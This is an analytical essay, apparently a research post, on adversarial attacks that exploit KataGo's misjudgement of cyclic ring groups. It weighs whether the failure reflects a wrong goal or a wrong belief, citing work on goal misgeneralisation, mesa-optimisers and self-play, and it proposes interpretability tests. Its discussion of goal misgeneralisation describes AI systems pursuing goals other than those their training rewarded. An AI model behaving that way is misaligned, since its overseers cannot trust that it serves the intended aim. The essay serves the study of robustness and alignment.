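$$0.999\times 0.5=0.4995$$

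That lowers KataGo's Elo rating by about a third of a point, far too little to notice. But an opponent who can create a ring in every game could still beat it nearly every time. More matches like Shin's would therefore improve estimates of KataGo's strength but reveal little about its blind spots.

Casual wins are also hard to interpret. "KataGo" could mean a 2022 network on a phone or a 2026 network on four graphics cards, and an account of a game often leaves out the network and the number of visits. People are also more likely to report wins than losses. If an attack works only 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times still has a chance of

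$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

of winning at least once. To estimate how reliable an attack is, researchers need to fix the program's settings and count every attempt, as Pelrine did in his 15 games on KGS.

A single recorded game can prove that a weakness exists, because anyone can load the deciding position into the same network and check which move it chooses. A lack of casual wins is much weaker evidence that a program has no such weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either the passing weakness or the ring weakness before their own programs did.

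## A wrong aim or a wrong belief about the board

When KataGo lets an opponent capture a large ring of its stones, it may be aiming at something other than winning, or it may be trying to win while wrongly believing that the ring will survive. Its network might also have no aim and only match shapes to moves. Here, *belief* means only a forecast in the network's outputs, such as who will own a point at the end of the game.

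### Pursuing the wrong goal and failing at the right one

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when a program in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In a *capability* failure, by contrast, the program stops doing anything sensible, for instance by getting stuck.

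In their account, ability roughly corresponds to knowledge of how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to knowledge of what earns a reward. KataGo would have the wrong goal if it predicted the capture of its ring but did not count this as a loss, and it would lack ability if it failed to predict a capture that it would count as a loss.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set stricter conditions. The program must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The program need not represent any goal internally. They count a program as capable of a task if it needs only a little extra training or prompting to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

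By this standard, the 2022 network was capable of defending against the original cyclic adversary, since learning to do so took less than 0.1% of the compute of its original training. But nine rounds of retraining did not make it capable of defending rings in general. So whether KataGo meets the first condition depends on how broadly we describe the task.

It is harder to find another goal that KataGo's play fits. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task that the program performs nearly as well as possible, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. In KataGo's lost games that task might be building rings, but an attacker has to lure KataGo into building them. We could invent a goal to fit the games, such as winning under rules that make rings impossible to capture, but then we could explain any mistake as the skilful pursuit of some other goal.

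Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares how probable a sequence of moves would be for an agent pursuing one of a list of goals and for a *device*, which follows a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program that walked to where the goal used to be was an agent. For a program that had memorised a route and then got lost, the probability was 0.07. To apply the test to Go, someone would have to write the list of goals. The researchers also say that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments and that the test does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

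### What KataGo's choices leave open

Suppose KataGo must either save a ring or take five points elsewhere. Let $b$ be the value of the five points, $c$ the probability that KataGo gives to losing the ring if it plays elsewhere, and $L$ the cost that it attaches to losing the ring. It will play elsewhere whenever

$$b > cL$$

Under the weights in KataGo's search, five extra points are worth about 0.065, and turning a win into a loss lowers the value by 2. With the right aim, KataGo would abandon the ring if it put the risk below about 3%. A program that correctly expected to lose the ring, with $c=1$, would make the same choice if it subtracted only 0.05 for the loss. The choice depends only on the product $cL$, so we can't tell which factor is wrong from lost games, however many there are. A program with no aim could also make this choice, through a stored link between this kind of position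 and moves elsewhere.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% even after it can no longer save the ring, then collapses just before the capture. The collapse means that KataGo rates losing the ring as a disaster, so $L$ is about right, and the earlier estimates are too high because $c$ is far too low.

In CoinRun, the same kind of check gave the opposite result. Langosco and colleagues examined the network's *critic*, which estimates future reward much as KataGo's value head estimates the chance of winning. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Unlike KataGo's network, which places a high value on the stones it fails to protect, this network placed no value on the coin it had been rewarded for reaching.

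Ownership predictions also suggest a wrong belief. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network predicted that Black would own a ring that White was about to capture. This is a factual error, because an ownership prediction doesn't involve a preference about who should own the stones. A more direct check would be to look at what KataGo's own ownership head predicts for the same positions.

Most of this evidence concerns the value head, and the policy head may have learned something different. In another CoinRun test, the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been during training, but the *actor*, which chooses the moves, went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. KataGo's two heads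 share most of their network but learn from different targets, so they could differ in a similar way.

Retraining also helped more in CoinRun than in KataGo. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. In KataGo's nine rounds of retraining, about 10% of the data came from games against ring attackers, but the retrained program still lost to a new ring. If a program has the skills it needs but uses them for the wrong goal, a few examples that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may be enough to correct it. Teaching it a missing skill should take more examples. The comparison is loose, because nobody trained an adversary to choose where the coins went.

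### Where KataGo could have an aim

KataGo's aim could lie in its search, its network or both. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser. It keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, and it does not search for anything. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

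KataGo as a whole is an optimiser by this definition, but a programmer wrote its search. Hubinger and colleagues describe the best Go programs as hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. They suggest that a network may gain less from learning to search for itself when the search is already supplied. KataGo's network may therefore have no aim of its own, even though training shaped its outputs to help the program win.

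The program's aim is exact only where a line of search reaches the end of the game and the code counts the score. Elsewhere, it relies on the value head's estimate. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar design, a hand-written search with a network that learns to predict the objective, as a way to avoid some sources of misaligned goals. They warn that the training data would still not determine what the network predicts in unfamiliar situations. The cyclic attack is a clear example of this problem.

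KataGo's value head also makes it hard to separate aim from belief, because it predicts what will happen and what it will be worth in a single number. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a program that learns to predict outcomes and reward in two separate parts. Improving the outcome predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the reward predictions are biased, it could also worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the program would plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

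Giving the program more search is a rough version of this test, because it improves the program's forecasts without changing the value head. In most of the ten decisive positions that Wang's team examined, KataGo switched to the winning move once it had searched enough. A program with the wrong goal should have kept abandoning its rings. This is good evidence that the program as a whole has a wrong belief, but it does not show that the network has an aim, because the search gets its aim from the code.

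### What the theory of self-play promises

KataGo's mistake about rings survived some 57 million games of self-play, although theory seems to promise that self-play removes such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point to idealised forms of self-play that provably become unexploitable, such as *fictitious play*, which George Brown described in 1951:

1. Each player keeps a record of every strategy that the opponent has used.
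2. Each player finds the best possible reply to a random draw from that record.
3. Each player uses this reply next, which adds it to the opponent's record, and the process repeats.

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the strategies in these records converge on an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the shares of rock, paper and scissors each approach a third. Without the record, each new strategy would answer only the latest one, so play would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever, and an opponent who knew the latest strategy would always win.

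KataGo's training differs from this ideal in several ways. The current network plays against itself rather than an opponent drawn from all past networks. Each training step improves the network somewhat but does not find the best possible reply. The finished program is a single network, not a mixture of all the earlier ones. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang says some specialists consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies.

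The most important difference is in which positions count. A true best reply takes account of every position that either player could bring about, while KataGo learns only from positions that its own games reach. Let $d(s)$ be the frequency of position $s$ in self-play, $a(s)$ its frequency in games against an adversary, and $e(s)$ the network's error there, from 0 to 1. Then

$$\sum_s a(s)\,e(s)\;\le\;\left(\max_s \frac{a(s)}{d(s)}\right)\sum_s d(s)\,e(s)$$

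The sum on the right is the average error in self-play, which training reduces. The sum on the left is the average error against the adversary. If the adversary makes certain positions 500 times as common as they are in self-play, a network with an average error of 0.002 in self-play can still have an error of 1 in every position against the adversary. If the adversary reaches a position that never occurs in self-play, the ratio is infinite, and a low training error puts no limit on the error in that position.

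Self-play can also settle into a state that leaves the error uncorrected, because two copies that both evaluate a ring as safe never play the moves that would expose it. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the players' beliefs agree with everything that happens in their games but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes.

Random exploration could expose the error, but it would rarely do so because capturing a ring takes a sequence of several unlikely moves. If a program chose each of five necessary moves 5% of the time during self-play, it would play all five in about three of every ten million attempts. If rings appeared in 0.1% of 57 million games, there would be 57,000 attempts, and we would expect about 0.02 captures in all of training. The real number is probably higher, because moves that attack a ring often have other uses.

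A commenter in the same discussion imagined adversarial training on a network that could not recognise rings in general. It might learn to avoid rings in the top left corner, then lose to rings in the top right. While learning to avoid those, it would forget how to avoid the first ones, and this cycle would continue around the board indefinitely. The nine rounds of attack and defence did not produce such a cycle, perhaps because the victims' training data always included the old games.

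Czarnecki and colleagues' argument about transitivity gave another reason to expect few weaknesses. They compared games of skill to a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at its upper end, so cycles should be rare among the best players. Yet KataGo loses to the adversary, the adversary loses to an amateur, and the amateur loses to KataGo.

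The attack may be compatible with this picture. If a player's exploitability is $\varepsilon$, no opponent can average more than $\varepsilon$ against it. A nearly perfect player can therefore belong only to cycles in which the opponent that beats it has a very slight average advantage. KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94, so it may be far from perfect play even though it is far above any human. The attack does, however, refute the assumption that superhuman programs play close enough to perfectly for large cycles to disappear. Ordinary ratings do not measure how far a program is from perfect play, so the argument gives little assurance about any particular program.

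A different training objective might give rare positions more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average result with training that minimises the largest *regret*, where regret is the gap between the best achievable result in an environment and the program's own. It shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately optimises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

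Similar reasoning applies to false beliefs about rare positions. If a network loses every ring it could have saved, and these losses decide 0.1% of its games, its average result falls by only 0.002, but its largest regret is 2, the difference between a win and a loss. In the paper's grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. Regret in a ring position is also hard to measure in Go, because the training process would first have to detect that a saving move exists.

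### A missing concept, a local error or a false choice

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that the networks fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature human amateurs learn easily. The best argument for this is that the networks still lost to attacks using new rings after retraining on millions of examples, while a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

The conclusion is too strong if taken literally. In the 2022 network, closing a ring with a single stone clearly changes the activations at layer 26, so the network must represent the difference in some form. Amateurs can defend a ring without a concept of rings, by counting its liberties as they would for any other group. The networks seem to lack a way of judging groups that works for any shape.

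The LessWrong discussion connects this question to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners will converge on the same concepts because some ways of dividing up the world are much more natural than others. The essay's author had been certain that strong Go programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly, and took the attack as evidence against the hypothesis. The author thought KataGo might almost have these concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another.

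Later results fall somewhere between the two. Retraining did not remove the weakness, but most of the reliable new attacks still used rings. However, the adversaries' training did not reward them for finding a second weakness once they had found one.

One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the attack, because it exploits mistakes in the programs' concepts and people can describe it in ordinary Go terms. In the same thread, Wu reports trying ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero, and all three badly misjudged them. These programs seem to have converged on similar concepts, though not quite the human ones. But their architectures and training were also similar, so this is weak evidence about learners in general.

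Others think KataGo has the right aim but has learned something wrong about certain positions. Much of the evidence fits this view, including Wu's finding that the misjudgement disappears when he edits the board to break the ring.

One problem with this view is that the passing attack and the gift attack exploit errors that don't involve rings. A supporter could call each of these another false belief, but then the view can fit any loss, and it predicts nothing until someone says in advance which facts about the board the network will get right. Much of the evidence for a sound aim also comes from the whole program, whose search code supplies one. The collapse in the value head's estimate shows that the network correctly predicts the result once the ring is gone, but a network could do that without having an aim.

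It may also be a mistake to ask whether the network learned an objective or patterns. KataGo's value head has no definition of winning to consult, so it relies on what it learned from the results of past games. For such a network, knowing the aim of Go may amount to making good estimates based on those games. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a learner can do better with ready-made intermediate goals, because working out how each action serves a distant goal takes a lot of computation. Their example is that evolution gave people a desire for food and an aversion to pain, not the goal of spreading their genes. Liberties, eyes and territory play a similar role in Go for both people and networks.

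The network's estimates do come from learning from cases, but such learning can have different results. A person who learns addition from examples may end up with a method that works for any numbers, or she may memorise the sums she has seen. Testing her on familiar sums won't show which she has done. Experiments could test KataGo by changing one fact that decides the game, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the network's estimate changes correctly.

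### Look-ahead in chess and parity in Nim

Jenner and colleagues found that disturbing the representations of later moves in Leela's chess network affects its choice of the current move, which suggests that a network can do more than match patterns, even without search. KataGo's network might look ahead in a similar way in ordinary fights, but the chess result does not show whether it does, or whether such lookahead would extend to rings.

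Ngo and colleagues cite concepts such as "king safety" in AlphaZero's chess network as an example of a program learning robust representations of outcomes, but finding a concept inside a network does not show that the concept is robust. KataGo judges groups extremely well in ordinary positions but still misjudges groups that form rings.

The game of Nim shows a different limit. Players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Players can determine exactly who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play, and otherwise she can win.

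| Heap sizes | In binary | Ones in each column | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 011, 101, 110 | 2, 2, 2 | Loses |
| 3, 5, 7 | 011, 101, 111 | 2, 2, 3 | Wins |

In Nim, a single extra object can reverse the result, so someone who could see only the heaps of 3 and 5 would know almost nothing about who was winning. Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style training can learn Nim on small boards but slows sharply as the boards get larger.

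Go positions are usually easier to evaluate than Nim positions, because even part of a board gives some idea of who is ahead, and a network can combine many such clues. A race around a ring is more like Nim, since one liberty can decide it. Nim has a very simple aim, so a simple aim evidently does not make positions easy to evaluate. Difficult positions also come up in every game of Nim, so rarity cannot explain the failure there. With rings, rarity and the difficulty of the calculation may both contribute.

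### Tests that could separate the readings

Wu's tests with edited boards and a changed superko rule concern how the game works, as does Wang and colleagues' comparison of activations. Changing the scoring rule would be different, because it changes what counts as winning and leaves the stones where they are. KataGo's network receives the scoring rule as an input, so the test needs no retraining:

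1. Collect ordinary boards near the end of a game, and boards like those from the passing attack, with hopeless stones scattered around.
2. For each board, set the input to a scoring rule under which passing wins, and then to one under which passing loses.
3. Record the probability that the policy head gives to passing and the value head's estimate, both without search.
4. As a control, repeat this on boards where both rules give the same winner.

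| How the network uses the rule | Ordinary boards | Boards with scattered stones |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the result from it | Passes much less when passing loses | Passes much less when passing loses |
| Has learned when it usually matters | Passes less when passing loses | Little change |
| Ignores it | Little change | Little change |

Wu's superko test comes closest to this, but superko determines which moves are legal, not who has won. There appears to be no published result for the scoring rule.

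A finer test would vary the extra points that White gets for moving second, which KataGo's network also receives as an input. Researchers could take a board with a doomed black ring and raise White's extra points until the network's estimate of Black's chance of winning falls to 50%. The number of extra points at which this happens is the network's estimate of Black's lead on the board. If Black's estimated chance fell steadily as White's points rose, the network would be properly accounting for what each side needs to win. For the ring in the earlier diagram, the break-even number should be roughly 60 points too high if the network predicts that the ring will survive.

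An even easier test would be to set the search's weight on the margin of victory to zero. If the secondary aim of winning by more points contributes to KataGo's losses, the adversary should then win less often.

The activation-patching test described earlier would copy channels M4 and K15 from a board with a broken ring into a run on the closed one. It would be more informative if researchers also recorded the ownership head's output. If the predicted owner of the ring switched from Black to White and Black's winning chance fell, the channels would represent a belief about the ring. If the winning chance fell but the predicted owner stayed the same, the channels would more likely be part of a general evaluation of the game. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

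The method that Jenner and colleagues used in chess could show whether the network computes the capture in advance. When a ring has one liberty left, researchers could disturb the network's activations at that liberty and, separately, at other empty points. If the network does compute the capture, disturbing the last liberty should change its estimate much more than disturbing the other points. Repeating the test on open chains with one liberty left would show whether the network looks ahead less reliably when the stones form a ring.
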